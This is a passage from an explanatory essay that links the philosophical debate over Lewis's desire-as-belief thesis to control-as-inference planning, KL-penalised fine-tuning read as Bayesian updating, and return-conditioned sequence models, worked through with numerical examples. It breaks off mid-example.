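1. Suppose Nora learns that $A$ is true. The weights in $V(A)$ were already probabilities given $A$, so they stay the same. If she also values each complete possibility as before, $V(A)$ doesn't change.
2. By the thesis, $V(A)$ was equal to $P(A^*)$ before she learned $A$. Afterwards it is equal to her new probability for $A^*$, which is $P(A^* \mid A)$.
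3. So $P(A^* \mid A) = P(A^*)$. Learning that Meane got the job must leave her exactly as confident that it would be good.
4. This has to hold for every rational $P$, including any that she could reach by learning something else first.

The last requirement is the one that fails. Suppose Nora starts by giving the four combinations equal probability.

| | It would be good ($A^*$) | It would not be good |
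|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job ($A$) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meane doesn't get it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

So far there is no problem, since $P(A^*)$ and $P(A^* \mid A)$ are both 1/2. Then a cynical colleague, who is never wrong about the dean, tells her that the dean will turn Meane down only if hiring Meane would be good. Nora has learned "$A$ or $A^*$", which rules out the bottom-right combination and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. Now $P(A^*)$ is 2/3 but $P(A^* \mid A)$ is still 1/2.

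The thesis therefore requires Nora's desire that Meane get the job to rise to degree 2/3. But the colleague's remark ruled out none of the ways Meane could get the job and didn't change their relative probabilities. By Jeffrey's formula, she should want it as much as before.

The contradiction doesn't arise if Nora is already certain whether hiring Meane would be good, but a theory of desire must also cover people who are unsure. Requiring $V(A)$ and $P(A^*)$ to be only roughly equal doesn't help much. If Meane had only a 2% chance of the job, the same remark would raise $P(A^*)$ from 0.5 to about 0.98, while $V(A)$ stayed at 0.5. Hájek and Pettit add that replacing equality with proportionality fails for the same reason.

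### Changing the equation

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a small change, which is to make the belief conditional:

$$V(A) = P(A^* \mid A)$$

How much Nora wants Meane to get the job now depends on how likely that outcome is to be good, supposing that it happens. In the example, the strength of her desire and this conditional probability are both 1/2 before and after the colleague's remark, so the contradiction disappears.

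Lewis accepted that this equation is consistent but argued that it amounts to a different thesis, which he called desire by necessity. Jeffrey's averaging shows why. A complete possibility settles everything, including whether it is good, so Price's equation gives it a desirability of either 1 or 0. Let $G$ be the statement that one of the good possibilities is the actual one. The average for any $A$ is then simply the probability of $G$ given $A$:

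$$V(A) = P(G \mid A)$$

Lewis did not try to refute this. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Lewis called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". He objected that if $G$ is the same for everyone, all rational people who started with the same probabilities and had the same evidence would want the same things. He thought most anti-Humeans would want to say only that each person's beliefs settle what she desires, leaving room for equally well-informed people to want different things.

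Even so, the concession matters because it means a probability can play the role of a desire without contradiction. A version of the grid robot that ranked its moves by the probability of reaching the charger would fit the equation, with "the robot reaches the charger" as $G$. Campbell suggests that $G$ could differ between people, which would avoid Lewis's complaint. But two robots could then assign the same probabilities to everything and still head for different squares because their builders chose different $G$s, and a Humean could reasonably say that the choice of $G$ is the robot's desire.

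Campbell also argues that the original thesis already implies an equation of this form, so the probability of $A^*$ would always have to match a conditional probability. It would then be a mistake to treat $A^*$ as an ordinary column in the table. This helps the thesis less than it seems to, because Lewis had argued in 1976 that no statement's probability can always match a conditional probability. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could appeal to this earlier result, but says it is controversial.

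Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows goodness to come in degrees. His thesis is that people should want things according to the goodness they can expect from them:

$$V(A) = \sum_g g\,P(G_g \mid A)$$

Here $G_g$ is the statement that things are good to degree $g$. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, the equation becomes desire by necessity. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his equation, because they disagree about whether people's desires make an outcome good, and the equation leaves that open. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) showed that this thesis can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so its defenders have to give up one of the three.

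Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest changing the left-hand side instead. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely the action is to cause them, whereas Jeffrey weights them by how likely they are given that the action has happened. Hiring Meane presumably doesn't cause it to be good to hire Meane, so after the colleague's remark Nora can use her overall probability of 2/3 for $A^*$, and the two sides match. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that the problem can return. In one standard version of causal decision theory, the weights are the same as Jeffrey's if a person is certain how outcomes depend on what she does but uncertain about what is good.

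### Letting "good" change its content

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think anti-Humeans can avoid it by letting the content of "good" depend on the state of mind of the person using it. In the example, the new $A^*$ needs a probability of 1/2 after the colleague's remark. None of the three remaining combinations has that probability, and neither does any group of them. But the new $A^*$ could cover all of the top-left combination and half of the bottom-left one, which gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. In effect, half the possibilities in which Meane is turned down but would have been a good choice no longer count as ones in which Meane would have been a good choice.

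Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it was too easy, because there is nearly always *some* statement with the right probability, and nothing makes that statement mean "$A$ is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that some well-known theories make the content shift. On the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, for example, "it would be good if Meane got the job" means that the speaker approves of it. On some consequentialist theories, the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's probabilities, so what counts as right changes with those probabilities.

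These theories give a reason for the content to shift, but the equation holds only if it shifts by exactly the right amount. Subjectivism doesn't seem to ensure this. If Nora mildly approves of hiring Meane and is certain that she does, then $P(A^*)$ is 1 even though her desire is weak. Subjectivism also makes it hard to see how she and a colleague could disagree about Meane, since each would be reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that someone has gone wrong.

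### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep $A^*$ fixed but separate statements of fact from statements of value. They consider a person for whom the two are independent, so the probability of any combination is the probability of the facts multiplied by the probability of the values. Nora's table is like this at first, since each 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2. If she learns only facts, such as that Meane got the job, $P(A^*)$ stays at 1/2 and the contradiction does not arise. The colleague's remark leads to the contradiction because it mixes fact and value.

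Bradley and List think that once the remark has linked $A$ with $A^*$, there is no longer any reason to expect $V(A)$ to stay the same when Nora learns $A$. They don't deny that people learn of such links. Williams has a related doubt about whether every statement is one that a person could rationally learn on its own. But what Nora's colleague told her is quite ordinary, and people often take a trusted person's decisions as evidence of what is good.

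Bradley and List's solution also has a drawback when a person learns only facts. If Nora finds out that there will be no quarrels, the desirability of Meane's getting the job rises from 7 to 10 on her original scale. Yet her probability for a pure statement of value can't change, because she has learned only a fact. Bradley and List therefore think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts. Meane's getting the job is not such a description, since it leaves open whether there will be quarrels.

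### Wanting what has already happened

Bradley and List say that the first step of Lewis's proof loses its plausibility in some cases. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject it altogether. The usual interpretation of Jeffrey's $V(A)$ is that it measures how welcome the news that $A$ would be. A tautology $T$, such as "Meane gets the job or doesn't", is never news, so its desirability should always stay the same. By Jeffrey's formula, it is

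$$V(T) = P(A)\,V(A) + P(\neg A)\,V(\neg A)$$

As Nora becomes more certain that Meane got the job, the second term approaches zero, so $V(A)$ approaches $V(T)$. Jeffrey concluded that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". Economists who measure desire by what someone would give up to get a thing should agree, because nobody would give up anything for what she knows she already has.

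To apply this to the example, let the cases in which Meane isn't hired have value 0. Then $V(T)$ is $1/2 \times 1/2 + 1/2 \times 0 = 1/4$, so $V(A)$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when Nora learns that Meane got the job. The first step of Lewis's proof is therefore false on this measure, but so is the thesis, since $P(A^*)$ is still 1/2. If she hears the colleague's remark instead, every remaining value has to drop by 1/12 to keep the tautology's value at 1/4. $V(A)$ is then 5/12, while $P(A^*)$ is 2/3.

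Other values might make the two sides match in one of these cases, but they would not solve the more serious general problem. Everything Nora knows to be true has the same desirability as the tautology. If $A^*$ has a fixed content, the thesis therefore implies that once she learned that something had happened, she would be equally confident that it was good, whatever it was. So rejecting the first step blocks Lewis's proof but does not save the thesis he attacked.

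Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend that thesis. In a preprint of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), they argue that the content of statements about goodness has to shift as a person learns things, a view close to Hájek and Pettit's. They also think goodness must come in degrees, and support this with an example in which nobody learns anything. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so the equation gives her rescue a desirability close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

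Lewis had defended the first step by arguing that a complete possibility specifies what is good. If pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer forever, he says, that would be good, even though he gives the possibility almost no credence. Its value therefore doesn't depend on his opinions. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that anti-Humeans needn't accept that such claims exist. They also say that resetting the scale doesn't change how a person ranks the possibilities. Someone who wants to measure how good Nora thinks an outcome is, rather than how welcome the news would be, can keep the scale fixed, and Lewis's proof still works on that measure.

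### Besires that don't obey the equation

Lewis said he was defending Hume against only "one sort of opponent". His proof rules out an exact link, in which the strength of a desire always equals the probability the person gives to one fixed statement, whatever they learn. Gregory's view doesn't include this link, because he thinks the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person takes the reason to be. For example, someone may be certain that there is a slight reason to eat another biscuit. The exact link would make this desire as strong as a desire can be, but on Gregory's view it is weak.

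A single state can play the roles of both belief and desire without obeying Lewis's equation, although Lewis thought it made no difference whether one spoke of such states or of desires necessarily connected with beliefs. McDowell's kind person sees that her neighbour needs help and is moved by seeing it, but McDowell's account doesn't require the strength of her motive to equal a probability. The hen's food call also plays both roles, and it doesn't need to represent probabilities at all.

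The Humeans could still have been right if the equation had turned out to be consistent. Bradley and Stefánsson read it as a requirement of rationality, which an irrational person could break by believing that something was good without wanting it. Smith had already said that Humeans can accept such requirements, since two states that ought to go together may still be separate.

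## Control as inference: reward treated as evidence

Lewis accepted the equation he called desire by necessity, which measures how much a person wants something by the probability that things are good, given that it happens. Engineers have built methods for choosing actions on a similar idea. If it is raining and a detective learns that Nora reached the library dry, he infers that she probably took an umbrella. A machine could reason the same way about its own future. It assumes that it will arrive dry, works out what it would then probably have done when it left the house, and does that. The calculation uses only probabilities, and none of its steps refers to a desire.

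Engineers call this control as inference, where "control" means choosing actions. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman showed that his algorithm for estimating the state of a system also solves certain control problems. Hagai Attias (2003) proposed planning with an algorithm for models with hidden states, and Emanuel Todorov (2006) described a class of problems that are especially easy to solve as inference. Hilbert Kappen developed a continuous-time version, and Marc Toussaint (2009) adapted a method of approximate inference to planning. Levine (2018) showed in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that these approaches share one basic framework, and his derivation is now standard.

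### From reward to action

At each step $t$, the machine is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Levine adds a variable $O_t$, which is 1 if the step is "optimal" and 0 if it isn't. The reward $r$ fixes its probability:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

The reward has to be zero or negative, because a probability can't exceed 1. If some rewards are positive, subtracting the largest one from all of them makes them all zero or negative. A reward of 0 makes $O_t = 1$ certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −10 gives it a probability of 0.00005.

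The next step is to assume that $O_t = 1$ at every step. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible course of events $\tau$:

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \Big[\, p(s_1) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \Big] \exp\Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The part in square brackets is how likely the world is to respond in that way to those actions. The other part depends only on the total reward. The sign $\propto$ means the results must still be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

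Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a short corridor that takes two moves or a long one that takes four, and each move has a reward of −1. The short corridor gets a weight of $\exp(-2) \approx 0.135$ and the long one $\exp(-4) \approx 0.018$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities that the robot picks each corridor, 0.88 and 0.12. If its owner changes the reward for each move to −5, the robot takes the short corridor more than 99.99% of the time. When the rewards are scaled up enough, the method behaves like an ordinary planner that always takes the best action.

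In a longer task there are too many courses of events to list, so Levine works backwards from the last step. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the logarithm of the probability that every remaining step is optimal, given the current state and action, and let $V(s)$ be the same thing before the action is chosen. If the machine's actions have certain results, with $s'$ as the next state, then apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice:

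$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s') \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equations, the usual way to calculate a value function, take the largest Q instead of the logarithm of a sum. At the junction, the two Qs are −2 and −4, and $V$ is about −1.87. This value is the robot's average reward, −2.24, plus 0.37 for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Levine shows that the method maximises this total.

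The value function was the best candidate for a besire among the grid robot's parts. It is a stronger candidate here, because Q is now the logarithm of a probability and still determines what the robot does.

### Optimism about chance

The method has a problem when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a safe act has a reward of −1, and a gamble has a reward of either 0 or −10, with equal probability. Conditioning on $O = 1$ gives the first equation below, where $E$ is the average over possible next states. Levine recommends replacing it with the second.

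$$\text{Exact conditioning: } Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log E\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$
$$\text{Dynamics held fixed: } Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E\big[V(s')\big]$$

The first equation scores the gamble $\log(0.5 + 0.5\exp(-10))$, which is about −0.69, and the second scores it −5.

| | Safe act | Gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | −1 | −0.69 | 0.58 |
| Dynamics held fixed | −1 | −5 | 0.02 |

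Exact conditioning favors the gamble because it changes the probabilities of chance outcomes as well as of actions. Given that the robot gambled and that all went well, the probability that it won is over 0.9999. A detective who learns that a gambler came home happy should likewise infer that the gambler probably won, but a robot that plans this way is counting on luck. Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent has some control over how the world responds to it.

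The probabilities are correct. By definition, $O = 1$ has a probability of 0.50 after the gamble and 0.37 after the safe act, so a robot that aimed only to make $O$ true would be right to gamble. Its owner presumably wants a high average reward instead. Under exact conditioning, changing the bad outcome from −10 to −1,000 would hardly change the gamble's score, but it would matter a great deal to the owner.

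The repair lets the assumption that all goes well change the robot's actions but not its predictions about the world. This resembles the Humean separation of desire from belief. Levine finds the repair "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from plain conditioning, though he shows that it corresponds to a recognised kind of approximate inference. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, go further and argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. They found that the types previously used for planning are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

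### An action nobody has tried

A robot may also be uncertain because it hasn't yet learned what its actions do. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that control as inference can handle this uncertainty badly even in a very simple problem. An agent chooses repeatedly among several actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1.

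The sensible plan is to try the second action once. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing it. If the reward is −2, the agent switches to the first action, having received 3 less than if it had chosen that action from the start. The average loss is 1.5, and no plan does better over a long run of choices.

The version of control as inference that holds the dynamics fixed scores the second action by its average reward, which is 0. If the reward is 1 for the first action and 0.999 for each of the remaining ones, the agent picks the second action about 4% of the time when there are ten actions and 0.4% when there are a hundred. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the expected loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. With Thompson sampling, an older method that picks each action with its probability of being the best, the agent tries the second action half the time at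 first and loses only 2 on average.

The agent's evidence makes it 50% likely that the second action is best, but the method gives that action a "probability of optimality" of 4%. The method's number is therefore not the probability that an action is best, which rules out interpreting the machine as acting on its beliefs about which action is best.

O'Donoghue and colleagues favour a fix called K-learning, which takes the average that made the gamble attractive and applies it to the agent's own ignorance. The unknown action then scores $\log(0.5\exp(2) + 0.5\exp(-2))$, or about 1.33, which beats the first action's 1. Optimism helps here because the agent learns the action's reward for good from a single try, whereas the robot learns nothing about the next coin toss from winning one. They also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the only prize by going right at every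 step, with a small penalty each time. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, but soft Q-learning, which uses the soft Bellman equations, did not. They grant that control as inference can work extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Language models usually start from something better than equally likely actions. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model already gives every response $x$ a probability $\pi_0(x)$. Developers often want to raise the reward without losing what the model has learned, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. With a penalty of weight $b$, training tries to maximise

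$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - b \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL between the new probabilities $\pi$ and the old ones. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/b)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(x) = b \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + b \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the old probabilities and leaves

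$$J(\pi) = b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best new probability is proportional to the old probability times $\exp(r/b)$.

Suppose the coding agent can write only two patches for a bug. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and $b$ is 0.5.

| | Old probability | Reward | $\exp(r/b)$ | Product | New probability |
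|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that fails | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Patch that passes | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The new probabilities score about 0.25 on $J$, and the old ones score 0.1. Always writing the patch that passes scores −0.15, because the penalty for moving that far from the old probabilities is larger than the reward.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and $\exp(r/b)$ as the strength of the evidence. A doctor would make the same calculation after a positive test if 10% of her patients had the disease and a positive result was 7.39 times as likely in those with it as in those without it. The paper also derives the formula from Levine's variable. Subtracting 1 from both rewards and dividing by $b$ gives −2 and 0, so $O = 1$ has a probability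 of 0.135 for the patch that fails and 1 for the patch that passes. Conditioning on $O = 1$ gives the same result as before, 0.55 for the failing patch and 0.45 for the passing one.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Without a KL penalty, maximising reward drives a model towards a few top-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect. A method that moves a model towards a target distribution without maximising any reward gets results comparable to training with the penalty. They infer that training with the penalty works because it also moves the model towards a target distribution. That is a good reason to think of $\pi^*$ as the target of training, but $\pi^*$ is still defined partly by the reward.

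### How well current training fits the formula

Recent papers still use this result. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls it a "generalized Bayes update" with a "pseudo-likelihood", meaning a term that serves as evidence but isn't the probability of any observation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of a single response. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for training on verifiable rewards, such as the results of a test suite.

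The Bayesian reading is almost literal when the check has only two results, right and wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as $b$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the old model conditioned on the answer being right. If the old model gave two passing patches probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 and everything else failed, $\pi^*$ gives them 0.6 and 0.4 in the limit.

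A trained model may never reach this target. Dymetman tested a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, with a check that the first and last tokens match, which nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it chooses the third without access to the first. At $b = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $b = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Its outputs nearly always passed the check, but it gave little probability to most of the passing sequences, which conditioning would have kept. A more flexible model that could represent the target also collapsed when $b$ was small.

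Researchers disagree about the cause of such losses. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame how standard training measures the model's distance from the target, which penalises giving wrong answers much more than missing right ones. They trained models towards the conditioned distribution using other measures, and their method covered more of the problems on a theorem-proving benchmark than any earlier one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues instead that the target itself is concentrated under common settings. One way this can happen is that the formula multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by the same factor, so if one right answer was a hundred times as likely as another, it remains so. Both explanations could be correct. Developers typically set $b$ at 0.1 or less, according to *ARMOR* (2026).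 At 0.1, the passing patch in the table would have a new probability of 0.9996.

It is also unclear whether GRPO, a popular training method, maximises $J$. Dymetman treats it as if it does, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it "structurally different", since it scores each response relative to a group of others. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the penalty's effective weight falls as the model concentrates on one response, whereas in $J$ the weight is fixed. *Future-KL* therefore seems right that GRPO's exact objective differs from $J$, though the two might still be close in some cases.

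Some researchers now recommend dropping the penalty, which leaves the old model as a starting point but no longer a prior. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this kind of training and finds that the right answer with the highest initial probability eventually takes all the probability. The two equally rewarded patches that began at 0.06 and 0.04 would end at 1 and 0, whereas a Bayesian update on the fact that both were right would give 0.6 and 0.4. Stopping training early keeps the model closer to where it began, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often add little to this in practice. But it expresses doubt that the formal result of Korbak and colleagues holds for early stopping. The Bayesian reading is therefore exact for an ideal that much current training only approximates, and it is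 wrong for some current training.

### Whether O is a desire under another name

The detective had evidence that Nora arrived dry, but nobody observes that $O = 1$. Korbak and colleagues describe this evidence as the *assumption* that the model is optimal. A detective may also assume for the sake of argument that a suspect is guilty, but he doesn't then try to make the suspect guilty, whereas training changes the model to bring it closer to optimal.

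The assumption that $O = 1$ counts as a desire under Smith's test, because it survives evidence against it and leads the robot to try to make it true. Suppose the robot takes the gamble and gets −10. The probability that $O = 1$ is then only 0.00005, which is about as close as the robot could come to perceiving that $O$ is false. Someone who believed that all would go well would stop believing it at this point, but the planning program sets $O$ to 1 again for its next decision and chooses an action on that assumption.

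A defender could reply that $O$ isn't a state of the machine at all. Levine points out that one can delete it and multiply by $\exp(r)$ directly, so using it is "simply a notational convenience". This is correct, but the same question then arises about the reward. In the formula for a course of events, the factor in square brackets describes the world and the other factor doesn't, so the owner can still change the goal alone. The belief and the desire are still separate states after they are multiplied. The same is true of active inference, a theory of the brain that expresses goals as probabilities, if the goals remain a separate part of the model.

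Inferring an action is also different from doing it. Someone watching a chess game can work out what Black will probably play if Black goes on to win, without caring who wins. The robot differs from the spectator because its program carries out the actions it infers. The program could just as easily assume that at least one step at the junction was not optimal, and the same calculation would then give the long corridor a probability of 0.53. Both inferences are correct, so something other than inference has to determine which one the robot acts on, which is close to Hume's point that reason alone never moves the will.

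Training on a right-or-wrong check is a harder case for the Humean, because there $O$ can be a real event, such as the tests passing, and the training program observes it. Korbak and colleagues note that developers can get the conditioned distribution without training, by having the old model write patches and discarding those that fail. It is natural to locate the goal in the filter, since the model hasn't changed. But ideal training would give the network these probabilities directly, and the developers could then remove the filter. The finished model would write passing patches with no check in place and no reward to consult. (Other methods get a similar effect by conditioning a model on the total reward they want.)

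The finished probabilities don't show which part came from the old model and which from the reward. Levine notes that the prior probabilities of actions can always be absorbed into the reward. The model that writes the passing patch 45% of the time might have started at 10% and received a reward of 1 for passing, or started at 50% and received a reward of about −0.1 for passing, with the same $b$. The first training process favoured passing patches and the second discouraged them, but the resulting models would behave identically on this task. This is the best case for the view that one state can serve as both belief and desire, at least for a model that consists only of a list of probabilities. A neural network also has internal structure, and it might store its information and its goal separately.

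## Getting goals by conditioning a sequence model

A developer can get good actions from a predictor more simply than by training it on rewards. Suppose she has records of many past runs of a robot, some good and some bad. She trains a network to predict each action from the situation and how well the run turned out. To use the network, she inputs the current situation and a good outcome, and the robot takes the action the network predicts. The robot now pursues good results, even though the network has only learned to predict.

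### Making the result an input

Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed using the reward as an input instead. His network takes a command such as "get this much reward within this much time" and outputs an action.

The training examples are labelled in hindsight. Suppose the grid robot wanders for eight moves before it reaches the charger. The route is inefficient, but it accurately shows how to reach the charger in eight moves, and its last two moves show how to reach it in two. The training program takes every pair of times in the record and works out how much reward the robot received between them. It then trains the network to respond to a command for exactly that result with the action the robot took. A run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples. The robot can then try commands for more reward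 than it has ever received, and the program adds its new runs to the training data.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wrote each run as a sequence with three kinds of token: the remaining return (the total reward from that point on), the state and the action.

1. In training, the network sees the recent tokens and predicts the action that came next. It learns from bad runs as well as good ones.
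2. To start a new run, the user enters the return she wants and the starting state, and the network predicts an action.
3. A program carries out the action, subtracts the reward received from the target, adds the new state and runs the network again.

If every move has a reward of −1, the right target for the grid robot in the bottom-left square is −4, and after one move it is −3. In a similar problem, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks, and it found the shortest paths.

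The Decision Transformer's results were impressive for 2021. On simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while conservative Q-learning, then a leading method that learns a value function, averaged 63.9. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key long before it reached a door. After training on 1,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 72% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13%, but a network that only copied the successful runs succeeded 70% of the time.

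Later work has made that last comparison look more important. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small network to copy only the best tenth of the runs. When the reward came only at the end, this network beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine walking datasets, with about half as many weights and a third of the training time. But on Atari games with little data, the Decision Transformer did much better than copying the best tenth, so bad runs can still be useful when data are scarce.

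Robotics researchers still use conditioning, though usually not on the total reward. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a separate value function to estimate each action's "advantage", or how much better it was than what the robot would usually have done. The policy learns from all the actions, each labelled by whether its advantage was high, and when the robot is in use, the policy always receives the "high" label. This more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. *DistAL* (2026) just adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the end of the robot's written instruction.

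### The luck problem

Asking for a high return can go wrong when chance affects the result. Suppose past users of a machine chose equally often between two options. The safe option always pays 5. The risky one pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average is 1. With unlimited data, a model conditioned on a return $R$ gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

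where $\beta$ is how often past users took the action. For $R = 10$ the safe option gets 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0, and the risky one gets 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. So the model always takes the risky option and earns 1 on average, although merely copying the past users would earn 3.

This is correct as a prediction, since everyone who earned 10 took the risky option, so more data would not change it. Conditioning on earning 10 also assumes good luck, just as exact conditioning does in control as inference.

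The owner could ask for 5 instead, but she would have to know that 5 is the right number, and sometimes no number works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the only returns are 0 and 1. Suppose the good option returns 1 with probability 0.9, but past users chose it only 10% of the time. The bad option returns 1 with probability 0.1, and they chose it the other 90% of the time. Half of the 1s in the data then come from each option, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 picks the good option only half the time.

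Even so, that model wins 50% of the time, while the past users won 18%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" is what the owner wants more of. The improvement may be tiny. If past users chose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between copying the users and always taking the better option.

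On this account, asking for 10 fails because the owner wants a high average return, not more runs that return exactly 10. Russo's remedy is to label each past run a success or a failure at random, with the probability of success proportional to its return. Every run that earned 10 counts as a success, and so do about half of those that earned 5.

| What the model assumes | Probability of the safe option | Average payment |
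|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it copies past users) | 0.5 | 3 |
| The return is 10 | 0 | 1 |
| The return is 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The run won Russo's lottery | 0.83 | 4.33 |

Collecting new runs from the improved model and conditioning again would raise the probability of the safe option to 0.96.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found that a model can reliably achieve a goal it is given exactly when learning that a past run met the goal doesn't change what one would expect the world to have done in response to the actions. "The user took an option that pays 5 on average" meets this condition, but "the return was 10" doesn't, because a return of 10 means the gamble paid off.

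Their method, ESPER, is designed to find goals of the second kind. One network sorts past runs into groups, and another uses a run's group to predict how the world will respond. Training penalizes the first network when its grouping helps the second predict, so the groups reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. Each run is then labelled with its group's average return. In the example, the safe runs would be labelled 5 and the risky runs 1, so a request for 5 would produce the safe option. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won about 80% of games and a Decision Transformer about 60%.

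Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that conditioning on return finds a nearly optimal policy if the world is almost free of chance, the user knows the right target and enough past runs achieved it. Even then, the model can't in general join the good first half of one run to the good second half of another, though a planner with a map could. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls such limits fundamental, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the failure to join runs the central limitation.

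Language models partly avoid this problem, because adding a chosen token to a text is deterministic. But the coding agent also runs tests, and if a test sometimes passes by chance, conditioning on "the tests passed" favours patches that passed only by luck.

### Finding out and deciding

A predictor that acts can also go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that contains it. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize.

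That is the right thing to learn while the model is only watching, because if the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1. But suppose the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, as it should. If it picks box 1 and treats this choice like any other event in the record, it concludes that the prize is certainly in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

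The mistake can survive evidence against it. In another of their examples there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model doesn't know, so it starts with a probability of 0.2 for each machine. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should then be:

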